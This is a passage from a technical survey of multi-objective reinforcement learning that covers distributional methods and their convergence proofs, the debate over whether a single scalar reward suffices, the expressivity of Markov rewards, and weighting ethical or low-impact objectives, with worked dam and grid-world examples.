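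They recommend further work on methods that adjust the policy directly, because these optimise the whole policy rather than deciding separately in each state. Such methods often produce randomised policies, which some applications cannot accept. However, Röpke and colleagues found that their policies usually became nearly deterministic during training, and that they could make the final policy fully deterministic.

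## Does it help to learn the whole distribution of returns?

Learning the whole distribution helps when a nonlinear utility is applied to each run's return, as in expected scalarised return (ESR). An agent that knows the joint distribution of the return vector can calculate the expected value of any utility, which it cannot do from the average vector alone. For a fixed policy, repeated backups converge to the correct distribution, but the memory needed to store it on a grid grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Choosing actions is harder because the agent still needs its past reward in the state, and a published theorem that would remove this need is false.

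### What averages and separate distributions leave out

Storing the distribution prevents value function interference. In the earlier example, an agent that stores both outcomes of the first action, with their probabilities, can apply the utility function to each and get the correct utility of 9 instead of 5. Random tie-breaking between two such outcomes is also harmless, because any mixture of them still has an average utility of 9.

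*Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) gives a visual example. A car drives to a parking space, passing an obstacle on the left or the right equally often. Its average sideways position is zero, the same as for a car that drives straight through the obstacle, but the distribution shows that no run takes that route.

An agent may need to learn the joint distribution of returns, which records how the objectives vary together, rather than a separate distribution for each objective. Suppose one dam policy ends each season with irrigation and flood safety scores of (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, and another ends with (10, 10) or (0, 0) with equal probability. Under both policies, each score is 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the separate distributions are identical. But if the utility is the smaller of the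 two scores, it is always 0 under the first policy and averages 5 under the second. Separate distributions are enough if the utility is a sum of functions of single objectives, such as ln(x₁ + 1) + ln(x₂ + 1).

Under scalarised expected return (SER), the distribution adds nothing to the score of a policy, since the utility depends only on the average vector.

### The Bellman equation for distributions

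Let Z(s, a) be the distribution of the return vector after action a in state s. For a fixed policy π, the distributional Bellman operator is

(T_π Z)(s, a) = distribution of r + γ Z(s′, a′)

where s′ is the random next state and a′ is the policy's action there. The backup takes every possible return from the next state, multiplies it by γ, adds the reward, and weights the result by its probability. For example, suppose the reward is (1, 0), γ is 0.9, and the next state is equally likely to give (10, 0) or (0, 10). The result is (10, 0) or (1, 9), each with probability one half.

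Convergence requires a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The return distributions of the two dam policies are 10 apart, because every outcome of one is 10 away from every outcome of the other. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* that T_π is a contraction with factor γ in this distance. The proof pairs the outcomes of two distributions. A backup adds the same reward to both members of a pair and multiplies the gap between them by γ, and averaging over next states cannot make the largest distance grow.

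The Wasserstein distance is expensive to compute with several objectives, so researchers often use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs only averages over pairs of samples. One version is

MMD² = E‖X − Y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖ − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖

where X and X′ are independent draws from one distribution, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from the other. For the two dam policies, this gives 10 − 7.07 = 2.93, so the MMD is about 1.7. Wiltzer and colleagues prove that T_π contracts this distance by √γ, or about 0.95 at γ = 0.9. Raising the distances in the formula to a power α between 0 and 2 changes the factor to γ^(α/2). Many practical systems use a different MMD, based on Gaussian functions of distance, which lacks this guarantee for vectors.

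Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences*, instead compare distributions along random directions. Each direction is a weighted sum of the objectives, which turns every vector return into a single number. With equal weights of 1, for example, the first dam policy always gives a total of 10, while the second gives 20 or 0. For n samples and L directions, the computation time is proportional to L n log n, compared with about n³ log n for an exact Wasserstein distance. They prove a contraction for a fixed policy when all objectives share a discount factor. A second version, which searches for the direction with the largest difference, also allows the discount factors to differ.

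### Why storing the distribution is harder with vectors

Exact backups soon produce distributions too large to store. If every state can lead to every other, a process with ten states can have a million outcomes per state after six backups. A practical method therefore has to replace each new distribution with a simpler one, a step called projection. Wiltzer and colleagues study two ways to do this for a fixed policy.

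The first method stores m return vectors, called particles, and gives each a probability of 1/m. The natural projection picks the set of m particles closest to the new distribution in MMD. Even with a single reward, several sets can be equally close, and projecting two distributions can move them farther apart, so the projected backup may have no fixed point. Finding the closest set is also a hard clustering problem.

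The proposed remedy is to build each new particle by sampling. The algorithm draws a next state and one of that state's stored particles, multiplies the particle by the discount factor γ and adds the reward. It needs known transition probabilities or a simulator, and runs for a limited number of rounds, about 66 for 1,000 particles at γ = 0.9 and α = 1. With high probability, the error is then at most proportional to √(d/m), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of objectives and m is the number of particles. Keeping the same error bound with twice as many objectives therefore requires about twice as many particles, and halving the bound requires about four times as many. The estimates don't settle on a fixed point, because each round draws new samples.

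The second approach fixes a grid of return vectors and learns a probability for each. It projects a distribution onto this grid by finding the probabilities that minimise the MMD. This projection is unique and never moves two distributions further apart, so exact projected backups converge to a single fixed point. But with 50 points per objective, the grid grows from 2,500 points for two objectives to 6.25 million for four. At α = 1, halving the error bound takes about four times as many points per objective, or 64 times as many in total for three objectives.

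Learning on the grid from samples creates a problem that does not occur with a single reward. A learner observes one next state at a time, so it projects each sample separately and averages the results. The usual convergence proof requires this to give the same distribution as projecting the mixture of the samples. With a single reward it does, because the projection divides each outcome between its two neighbours on the grid in proportion to how close they are. With two or more objectives, the two distributions can differ. In an example from Wiltzer and colleagues, the grid consists of whole numbers from 0 to 3 in each objective, and the outcome is (1.5, 1.5) with probability 0.8 and (2.5, 0) with probability 0.2. Projecting the mixture gives the point (2, 1) a probability of 0.206, while projecting the outcomes separately and then averaging gives 0.241.

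The cause is the rule that probabilities can't be negative, which affects the two calculations differently. The remedy is to replace that rule with the requirement that the weights add up to 1. Projecting and averaging can then be done in either order, and the sampled method converges with probability 1 under the Robbins–Monro conditions. Its limit has the same error bound as the exact grid method. Converting the final weights back to ordinary probabilities raises the bound by about 5% at γ = 0.9 and α = 1. Without that conversion, an expected utility can fall outside the possible range. For example, weights of 1.1 on a utility of 0 and −0.1 on a utility of 10 give an expected utility of −1.

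Wiltzer and colleagues compared this method with the particle method of Zhang and colleagues, which moves particles by gradient descent and has no convergence proof. On 100 random processes with two objectives, the grid method improved sharply as they added points. The particle method did well with few particles but improved little with more, probably because particles got stuck in poor positions. With three objectives, the grid method could still do better but needed many more points.

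### Choosing actions brings back the jumps

All the guarantees so far are for evaluating a fixed policy. When the agent also picks the best next action, a small change in the estimates can again switch which action's values it copies. With distributions, this can happen even with a single reward. Suppose one action always returns 0.99 and another returns 0 or 2 with equal probability. The agent prefers the second, which averages 1. If the estimate for the first rises to 1.01, the agent copies that certain return instead. The estimates before and after this change are 0.02 apart, but at γ = 0.9 their backups are 0.9 apart in Wasserstein distance.

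Zhang and colleagues prove a convergence result for control, where the agent chooses actions to maximise the expected sum of its rewards. This expected sum converges to its optimal value because it follows the ordinary scalar Bellman equation. The result does not cover nonlinear utilities or guarantee that the joint distribution converges.

They built this into a neural network, multi-dimensional distributional DQN (MD3QN). In small mazes with a fixed policy, it accurately learned which rewards occurred together. They then trained it to play six Atari games, splitting each game's score into parts such as points for different monsters. MD3QN matched or beat a method that learns an average for each part, but on several games it did not beat one that learns only the distribution of the total score. This is unsurprising because the agent was maximising the average total, which doesn't depend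 on correlations between the parts.

For a nonlinear utility under ESR, the learner must combine the distribution of future returns with the reward already collected. If the augmented state includes both that reward and the time, exact backups give the right expected utilities. This also holds for infinite runs if the utility is K-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most K when the objectives change by a total of 1. After n backups, the initial guess affects only rewards from step n onwards, so the error in expected utility at the start of a run is at most Kγⁿ times the largest distance between two possible returns.

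But a designer who knows the utility doesn't need distributions for this. Ordinary Q-learning on the same augmented states, with the change in utility as the reward, stores just one number per action. Distributions are more useful for evaluating a finished policy under several utilities, because the agent learns only one distribution per policy.

### A deep Q-network for nonlinear utilities

In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026) use joint distributions to choose actions under ESR. Their network, MO-CDQN, predicts a probability for each point on a grid of future return vectors. To choose an action, the agent adds its accumulated reward to every grid point, applies the utility, and averages the results.

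Their theory uses Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which implies that the expected values of a K-Lipschitz utility under two distributions differ by at most K times the Wasserstein distance between them. For a fixed policy and any K, the expected utilities therefore converge as the distributions do. This result does not cover a utility with a sharp threshold, because a tiny change in the return can change the utility by a large amount.

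Chouaki and colleagues state a stronger theorem about control, that each backup multiplies differences in expected utility by at most γK and is therefore a contraction when γK is below 1. This cannot be right even for a single reward. If the utility is half the return, K is 1/2, but a backup with only one available action multiplies differences by exactly γ, rather than at most γ/2.

Changing the factor would not make the theorem true for nonlinear utilities. Suppose the utility is the smaller of the two objectives, for which K is 1, and two tables give next returns of (0, 2) and (0, 0). Both have a utility of 0. If the reward is (1, 0) and γ is 0.9, the backups are (1, 1.8) and (1, 0), with utilities of 1 and 0. The difference in utility has grown from 0 to 1, which is impossible under any fixed factor. Duality limits the difference in utility between close distributions, but two distributions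 with equal utility can be far apart.

The conclusion that the fixed point is optimal also fails. Suppose an agent first receives (0, 10), then (0, 0), and finally chooses between (1, 1) and (10, 0). With γ = 0.9 and the same utility, the best discounted return is (8.1, 10), with utility 8.1. The operator in the theorem uses only the latest reward to select the next action. At the middle step that reward is (0, 0), so the operator selects (1, 1), which gives a utility of only 0.81 from the start.

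MO-CDQN takes all past reward into account when it acts, but its network predicts future returns from the state and action alone. Suppose utility is the smaller of the two objectives' totals, and an agent reaches a state with either (0, 10) or (10, 0), equally often. It can add (7, 7) and stop, or continue to a choice between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Continuing is worth 10 after either history if the agent then picks the objective it lacks. But the network's prediction combines both histories and gives each final reward half the probability, so continuing appears to be worth only 5, and the agent stops with 7. The acting rule also adds predicted future returns to a total discounted from the start of the run, without discounting them for the steps already taken. After ten steps at γ = 0.9, they should count for only about a third as much.

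In experiments on six tasks, MO-CDQN nevertheless learned better policies than EUPG and MOCAC, two methods that adjust the policy directly, although those methods had twice as many training steps. Chouaki and colleagues also tested a version in which five learners, each with its own utility, share their experience. The table shows median scores over five runs, with two objectives on Fruit Tree and three on Four-Room. DPMORL also adjusts policies directly.

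| Task and utility | MO-CDQN | Shared experience | MOCAC | EUPG | DPMORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit Tree, smaller objective | 4.11 | 4.81 | 2.04 | 3.07 | 2.99 |
| Fruit Tree, product | 24.78 | 36.04 | 10.64 | 23.98 | 24.80 |
| Fruit Tree, larger objective | 8.55 | 8.52 | 8.05 | 8.06 | 8.94 |
| Four-Room, product | 10.12 | 24.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 1.85 |

The shared version had 500,000 steps in total for all five utilities, and the other methods had 100,000 for each utility. The total was the same, but each learner in the shared version could use five times as much data. The main comparisons also don't include a deep Q-network trained on the change in utility, so they can't show how much of MO-CDQN's advantage comes from learning distributions. The grid limits the method to a few objectives because, with 21 points per objective, three objectives already need 9,261 probabilities for every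 action.

### Sets of distributions for unknown utilities

If the utility is unknown, the designer needs a set of policies, and under ESR the Pareto front of average vectors can omit the best one. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) proposed comparing distributions of returns instead. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) developed this into distributional dominance, which compares, for each vector v, the probability that a run does no better than v in any objective. One policy dominates another if its probability is not higher for any v and its distribution for at least one objective, taken alone, is strictly better.

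The undominated policies include the whole Pareto front. For two objectives, Röpke and colleagues prove that a policy has higher expected utility than any policy it dominates if utility rises with each objective and an extra unit of one objective is never worth more when the other is higher. Sums of the objectives meet both conditions, but their product and minimum fail the second because they reward balance.

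This exclusion matters in practice. Röpke and colleagues motivate their work with a patient whose utility is the product of a treatment's benefit and comfort, but their guarantee does not cover that utility. For example, a policy that gives (11, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability dominates one that gives (10, 10) or (0, 0) with equal probability. The dominating policy has an expected product of 0 and the dominated one has 50, so the method would discard the better policy. A policy is safe to discard for every increasing utility only if its outcomes can be matched with another policy's so that the other policy's outcome is at least as good in every pair.

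Their learning algorithm extends Pareto Q-learning by storing sets of distributions instead of sets of average vectors. It rounds the distributions and merges similar ones to keep the sets small. Even so, in random problems with 15 states, four actions and at most seven steps, it returned an average of 639 policies and took about 17 hours. About 3% of those policies were on the Pareto front. A second filter, which removes policies dominated by a random mixture of others, kept 53% of all the returned policies, which is still too many for a person to compare one by one.

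## Can a single reward number express several values?

A single reward number can express any goal that satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, provided that the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. If the reward can depend only on the current state and action, it can reproduce only those rankings of value vectors that are given by a weighted sum of their components. Even when a suitable reward exists, people may be unable to write it down before training, and much of the dispute over vector rewards is about this problem.

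### The case for one number

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that an agent could acquire all the abilities we associate with intelligence by maximising one reward. One of their examples is a squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger. To do that well, it has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals about the location. They also cite Go, where researchers once studied openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but the program AlphaZero learned all of them from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. They argue that in a rich enough environment, even a reward for collecting round pebbles could produce general intelligence, because an agent would collect more pebbles if it understood tides or could persuade people to help.

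"Reward is enough" (Silver et al., 2021) defines reward as a single number and states that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as aversion to risk. The paper treats multi-objective learning as a special case and argues for solving the general problem, because that solution would cover every special case, while solutions to special cases usually don't generalise.

"Reward is enough" distinguishes its hypothesis from the older reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the paper. The older hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. The newer one concerns the abilities an agent develops while pursuing some reward. It could be true even if many human goals had no matching reward, since an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles could become highly intelligent without doing anything people want.

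### The case for several

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agree that a single reward can produce some abilities, such as imitation, but argue that vector rewards are the more general case. A single number is a vector of length one, so methods for vectors also work for single rewards, but not the reverse. They add that weighted sums miss some trade-offs and that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can also use that knowledge to adapt quickly when priorities change, which an agent that has seen only the total reward cannot do.

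Critics of a single reward also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but it has produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. Some brain regions seem to compare these on a common scale, but their relative values vary, and food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is good evidence about how brains work, but it doesn't show that a single reward is inadequate. If hunger is part of the state, one reward function can give 5 for food when the animal is hungry and 1 when it is full.

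Their last argument is about safety. The pebble collector resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips consumes all the world's resources. Adding a second reward component helps only if it measures something people want to protect, so an agent rewarded separately for pebbles and shells would be just as dangerous.

### Five axioms for a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a single reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. The table lists the five axioms a goal must satisfy and an example goal that violates each.

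| Axiom | Requirement | Goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options either tie or have an order | Ranking by dominance alone, which leaves (10, 0) and (4, 4) unranked |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option keeps their order | Maximising the smaller average return (SER) |
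| Continuity | An option ranked between two others is as good as some gamble between them | Strict priorities |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference in their utility by a factor from 0 to 1 | Maximising the average of each run's smaller total (ESR) |

Ranking by the smaller average return violates independence. The returns (10, 0) and (0, 10) tie because the smaller component of each is 0. Mixing each equally with (0, 10) gives averages of (5, 5) and (0, 10), whose smaller components are 5 and 0, so they no longer tie.

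ESR satisfies the first four axioms because it is an average of utilities. A nonlinear utility can violate the fifth, because reward already collected can reverse the order of preference between two futures. Under the fifth axiom, an earlier transition can only multiply the difference in value between the two futures by a factor from 0 to 1, which can't reverse their order.

The Bellman recursion follows from the axioms in a few lines. The first four guarantee a utility u for every history, such that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher average utility. Set the utility of the empty history to 0. For a step t followed by either of two futures h and h′, the fifth axiom gives

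u(t, h) − u(t, h′) = γ(t) [ u(h) − u(h′) ]

If h′ is the empty history, this becomes

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where r(t) is the utility of the step on its own. The reward therefore depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, and the proof checker Lean has verified the theorem. The discount factor γ(t) may differ from step to step, so ordinary discounting with a constant γ requires a further restriction. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a plain undiscounted sum also needs an extra axiom, called additivity.

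If a goal satisfies only the first four axioms, a single reward can still express it. This reward is the change in utility at each step, which may depend on the whole history. Silver and colleagues allow such a reward because they let the environment's signals, including reward, depend on the full history. Nonlinear utilities under ESR therefore don't contradict their view that one number can represent aversion to risk. But strict priorities and nonlinear utilities under SER are counterexamples to Sutton's hypothesis if we count them as goals.

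Limits on average returns can violate both independence and continuity, as Bowling and colleagues point out. Suppose the dam operator wants to maximize flood safety while keeping average irrigation at 4 or more. With returns written as (irrigation, flood safety), B (4, 4) meets the limit and C (0, 10) does not, so B ranks higher. Mixing each equally with A (10, 0) gives (7, 2) and (5, 5). Both mixtures meet the limit, but the one with C ranks higher because it has more flood safety, so independence fails. Continuity fails because A ranks between B and C, but any gamble between B and C that gives C some chance misses the limit and so ranks below A. The two examples in their paper can't both be right, because the same history has to meet the limit in one and miss it in the other.

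Some researchers reject the axioms as a definition of a reasonable goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a single reward excludes goals that people can't compare or measure on a common scale. But Shakerinava and colleagues point out that, by Hausner's theorem, anyone who accepts completeness, transitivity and independence needs a vector reward only when some goals take strict priority over others.

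### Sets of acceptable policies

A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, as in ordinary Q-learning. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for some processes and some sets of deterministic policies, no such reward makes every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse.

Their example has two states and two actions. Suppose a dam operator chooses whether to release water in odd weeks and whether to release it in even weeks. Releasing only in odd weeks or only in even weeks is acceptable, but releasing every week or never is not. With a Markov reward, the reward for releasing in an odd week doesn't depend on what the operator does in even weeks. The two acceptable policies together contain one release and one non-release for each kind of week, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total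 value, so the acceptable policies can't both be better than the unacceptable ones.

The result holds only if the state leaves out what the operator did last week. If the state includes it, a reward of 1 for doing the opposite of last week expresses the task.

All acceptable policies must be optimal, so they must tie exactly, which rules out some more sets of policies. Suppose releasing every week is the only unacceptable policy. No Markov reward can make the other three policies tie and also make them better than releasing every week. If they don't have to tie, a penalty for each release makes all three better. Abel and colleagues tested random sets of policies in small processes, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were impossible to express, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from each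 other.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the theorem as applying to every finite process. This is too strong, because in a process with one state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest can express any choice of which actions are acceptable.

### Vectors with thresholds

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that vector rewards can express such sets if a policy counts as acceptable when its value vector meets a threshold in every component. In the dam example, let each week with a release earn (1, −1) and each week without one earn (0, 0), with γ = 0.9 and thresholds of 2 and −8. A policy is then acceptable if its discounted number of releases is between 2 and 8. This number is about 5.3 for releases in odd weeks only, 4.7 for even weeks only, 10 for every week and 0 for never, so the thresholds correctly accept the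 first two policies and reject the other two.

Miura proves that a vector reward with a threshold on each objective can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy has the same discounted action frequencies as an unacceptable one. Each deterministic policy lies at a corner of the set of attainable frequencies, so a threshold on one objective can exclude one unacceptable policy while keeping all the acceptable ones. Excluding them all may take as many objectives as there are unacceptable policies.

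The extra expressiveness comes from the thresholds, since a weighted sum of the same vectors would be another Markov reward. The guarantee covers only deterministic policies. If the operator tosses a coin at the start to choose between releasing every week and never releasing, the average is 5 releases, which meets both thresholds even though every run follows an unacceptable policy.

### Ranking every policy correctly

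Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study when a single Markov reward can rank all policies, including randomised ones, in the same order as a multi-objective criterion. They prove that it can do so only if the criterion is equivalent to a weighted sum of the objectives. Apart from degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot express strict priorities among objectives, maximising the smallest average return, or limits on average returns.

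For example, suppose an agent in a single state chooses between two actions with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), and γ = 0.9. If it takes the first action with probability x, its value vector is (10x, 10(1 − x)), and the smaller component is highest at x = 1/2. The value under any scalar Markov reward is linear in x, so it can't rise until x = 1/2 and then fall.

The general proof uses discounted action frequencies. The value under a Markov reward is a linear function of these frequencies, and so is each component of the value vector. If two policies with the same value vector always rank equally, any change in the frequencies that does not change the vector must also not change the value under the Markov reward. That value is therefore a weighted sum of the vector's components, plus a constant.

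The published proof needs two repairs. It assumes that policies with equal value vectors rank equally, but the paper's definition of a criterion doesn't require this. It also treats the set of attainable frequencies as having no boundary, although the frequencies of deterministic policies lie on its boundary. Starting the argument from a policy that takes every action with positive probability solves the second problem.

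The result assumes that a reward must rank every policy correctly, so a reward fails if it misorders even one pair of bad policies. If the designer cares only about which policy is optimal, a Markov reward can make any deterministic stationary policy optimal, for example by giving 1 for each action that the policy would take and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter test by arguing that learners in complex tasks rarely find the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

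### Objectives with different discount factors

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, found a problem that affects even plain sums. Each day, an agent either plays, for a reward of 0.5 discounted at 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 discounted at 0.9. Adding the two discounted returns gives these values:

| Plan | Value on the first day |
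|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no Markov preference can combine objectives with different discount factors while meeting three conditions: it satisfies the first four axioms above, it ranks two options equally whenever every objective does, and the plans it ranks highest now still rank highest later. By John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, the first two conditions force the combined value to be a weighted sum. If play has weight w, and two futures are equally good for work but differ by 1 for play, their combined values differ by w. Delaying both futures by a day shrinks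 the difference to 0.5w, so the combined discount factor must be 0.5. The same argument with futures that differ only for work gives 0.9, a contradiction.

Keeping the rewards as a vector doesn't solve this. Suppose vector Q-learning gives each component its own discount factor and chooses the action whose components have the largest unweighted sum. If all values start at zero, exact backups converge to a policy of always playing, under which playing is worth 1.0 and working for a day first is worth 0.8.

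The proof assumes that the weights can't depend on the past. Pitis removes this assumption by multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one day, play has weight 0.5 and work has weight 0.9. Playing again and then working is now worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. This method adds only one number per objective to the state.

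The drawback is that the first day's preferences then determine every later decision, even if people's preferences change. Pitis suggests letting the influence of old weights fade. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day of play. With slow fading, it plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day. This plan is worth 3.198 by the first day's preferences, compared with a maximum of 3.200.

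### Writing the reward before training

The existence of a suitable reward is not enough. For example, there is always a reward function that gives 1 for each action a chosen policy would take, but a designer who could write it would already know what the agent should do in every state.

Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a Markov reward for a set of acceptable policies or reports that none exists. It uses linear programming and compares the acceptable policies only with policies that differ from one of them in a single state. This is enough because if the acceptable policies have higher value than all of these, they have higher value than every other policy too. But the designer has to list the acceptable policies and know the transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single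 reward that works in all of them.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this difficulty with a practical example, the instruction that a robot should always be able to return to its starting point. In a known building, the designer can penalise entering any room whose door locks behind the robot. In an unknown building, the designer can't identify those rooms in advance, and no fixed reward for states and actions works in every building. Splitting such a reward into components wouldn't help, since each component would need the same information.

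Vector rewards are more useful when the designer knows what to measure but not how much each part should count. Vamplew and colleagues argue that, even if a suitable single number exists, people are unlikely to get it right on the first attempt. They propose training policies for many trade-offs, letting an overseer choose one, and reviewing the choice after seeing the results. Keeping the objectives separate also helps when something unexpected happens. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. An agent that tracks both objectives could recognise that it doesn't know the right trade-off, and ask a person or shut down safely.

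## How are objectives that express human values weighed in practice?

A designer can set the trade-off between objectives before training, the agent can learn it from people's comparisons, or a user can set weights or pick a policy afterwards. In a small, fully known task, a designer can calculate a weight large enough that every optimal policy follows an ethical rule. Learning from comparisons works for two objectives, but with three or more, people must make their comparisons under stated weights or for one objective at a time. In every case, the result depends on the units of the rewards and on whether each reward measures what people care about.

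### Calculating an ethical weight

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a review, found that many projects add an ethical reward to the ordinary one. If the ethical reward has too little weight, the agent gains by breaking the rule. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, show how to calculate a sufficient weight, a procedure they call ethical embedding. Their reward vector has three components:

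- The individual reward measures success at the agent's own task.
- The normative reward is negative when the agent breaks a rule and zero otherwise.
- The evaluative reward is positive when the agent does something praiseworthy and zero otherwise.

An ethical policy has the highest attainable value in both the normative and the evaluative component. An ethical-optimal policy also has the highest individual value among ethical policies. The individual reward gets a weight of 1 and both ethical rewards get the same weight w. The algorithm then has three steps:

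1. Compute the policies that are best for some weights of the form (1, w, w), using an adapted version of convex hull value iteration.
2. Among these, find the policy with the highest sum of normative and evaluative value.
3. Find a w at which this policy beats all the others from every state.

One example is the Public Civility Game, in which garbage blocks an agent's path to its goal. The agent can throw the garbage at a neighbour, move it aside harmlessly or push it into a bin. It receives 20 at the goal and −1 at every other step. It also receives −10 for hitting the neighbour and 10 for using the bin.

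| Policy | Individual | Normative | Evaluative | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws garbage at the neighbour | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Moves it aside | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Puts it in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

Using the bin lowers the agent's individual value by 2.27 − 0.59 = 1.68 and raises its evaluative value by 2.4, so it gives the higher combined value when w, the weight on evaluative value, exceeds 1.68/2.4 = 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest a weight of 0.71, and an ordinary Q-learner trained on their combined reward learned to use the bin.

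Under these assumptions, a sufficient ethical weight w always exists because a finite process has finitely many deterministic policies. Each unethical policy has an individual advantage and an ethical shortfall, and it cannot be optimal once w exceeds the advantage divided by the shortfall. The designer needs a w above the largest of these ratios.

At w = 0.71, the bin policy scores 2.294 and moving the garbage aside scores 2.270, so an error of little more than 0.01 in each estimate could reverse their order. At w = 2, the scores are 5.39 and 2.27. The threshold also depends on the discount factor. The published values fit γ = 0.7, with the three policies reaching the goal after three, four and five steps. At γ = 0.9, the same routes would give a threshold of about 0.30, because the later reward for using the bin would be discounted less.

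The method requires a known process with finitely many states, correct ethical rewards, and at least one policy that maximises both ethical components. Without such a policy, good deeds can offset broken rules. Suppose one policy has normative and evaluative values of (0, 2) and another has (−3, 6). Their sums are 2 and 3, so a large w selects the policy that breaks the rule. The method separates the two components to prevent this, but then adds them with equal weights, which lets one offset the other.

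*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses a single ethical component. Its agent learns ethical and task Q-values at the same time and chooses actions by their weighted sum. In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues extended ethical embedding to several agents that pursue their own goals in a shared environment.

### Low-impact agents

A designer can write an ethical reward only for harms they anticipate. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) instead adds a reward that discourages changes to the environment in general. The researchers reason that changes the task doesn't require, such as a robot knocking over furniture, are usually unwelcome.

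Their impact reward is based on a potential, a number Φ(s) assigned to each state. One possible potential is minus the number of objects out of place. The reward for a step from s to s′ is then

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving a chair out of place gives −1 and putting it back gives +1. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so the agent can't gain reward by repeatedly making a mess and clearing it up. It also doesn't need to keep a record of its past impact, because the current state shows the total.

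The agent keeps separate values for its task and its impact, and chooses actions using rules based on lexicographic ordering. Vamplew and colleagues compared several such rules with ordinary Q-learning in small grid worlds, scoring each agent on a measure of desired behaviour that it never saw. In one of these worlds, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it into a corner is quick but irreversible, while pushing it sideways takes longer but can be undone. The potential-based reward had benefits in these experiments, but noisy Q-values caused trouble when the rule for choosing actions was nonlinear. Later tests on Space Traders showed that this problem can be serious near a threshold.

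Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, replaced the thresholds with smooth functions, partly because a designer may not know where to put a threshold. Their most successful version transforms each Q-value x and adds up the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

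For the dam, policy A (10, 0) scores 2.40 and policy B (4, 4) scores 3.22, so the agent prefers the balanced result. Losses count far more than gains. A policy worth (10, −2) scores −3.99, because the loss of 2 contributes −6.39. This version learned faster than the thresholded method of Vamplew and colleagues in a task where an agent carries bottles that break if dropped.

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) ranks the main task above avoiding side effects, but allows a fixed amount of slack on the main task. The agent learns the penalty for side effects after deployment, from human feedback or its own exploration. This ranking suits side effects that are a nuisance, but if the side effect is an injury, the agent will still give up no more of the main task than the slack allows to prevent it.

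### Rare bad episodes

A designer who limits harm also has to decide whether the limit applies to the average across episodes or to every episode. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley tested this in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026), using Craftax, a survival game where an agent gathers resources and fights monsters. In one task, killing harmless animals for food counted as a violation, and the agent could grow plants instead. An agent trained only on the game's score killed at least one animal in 95% of episodes.

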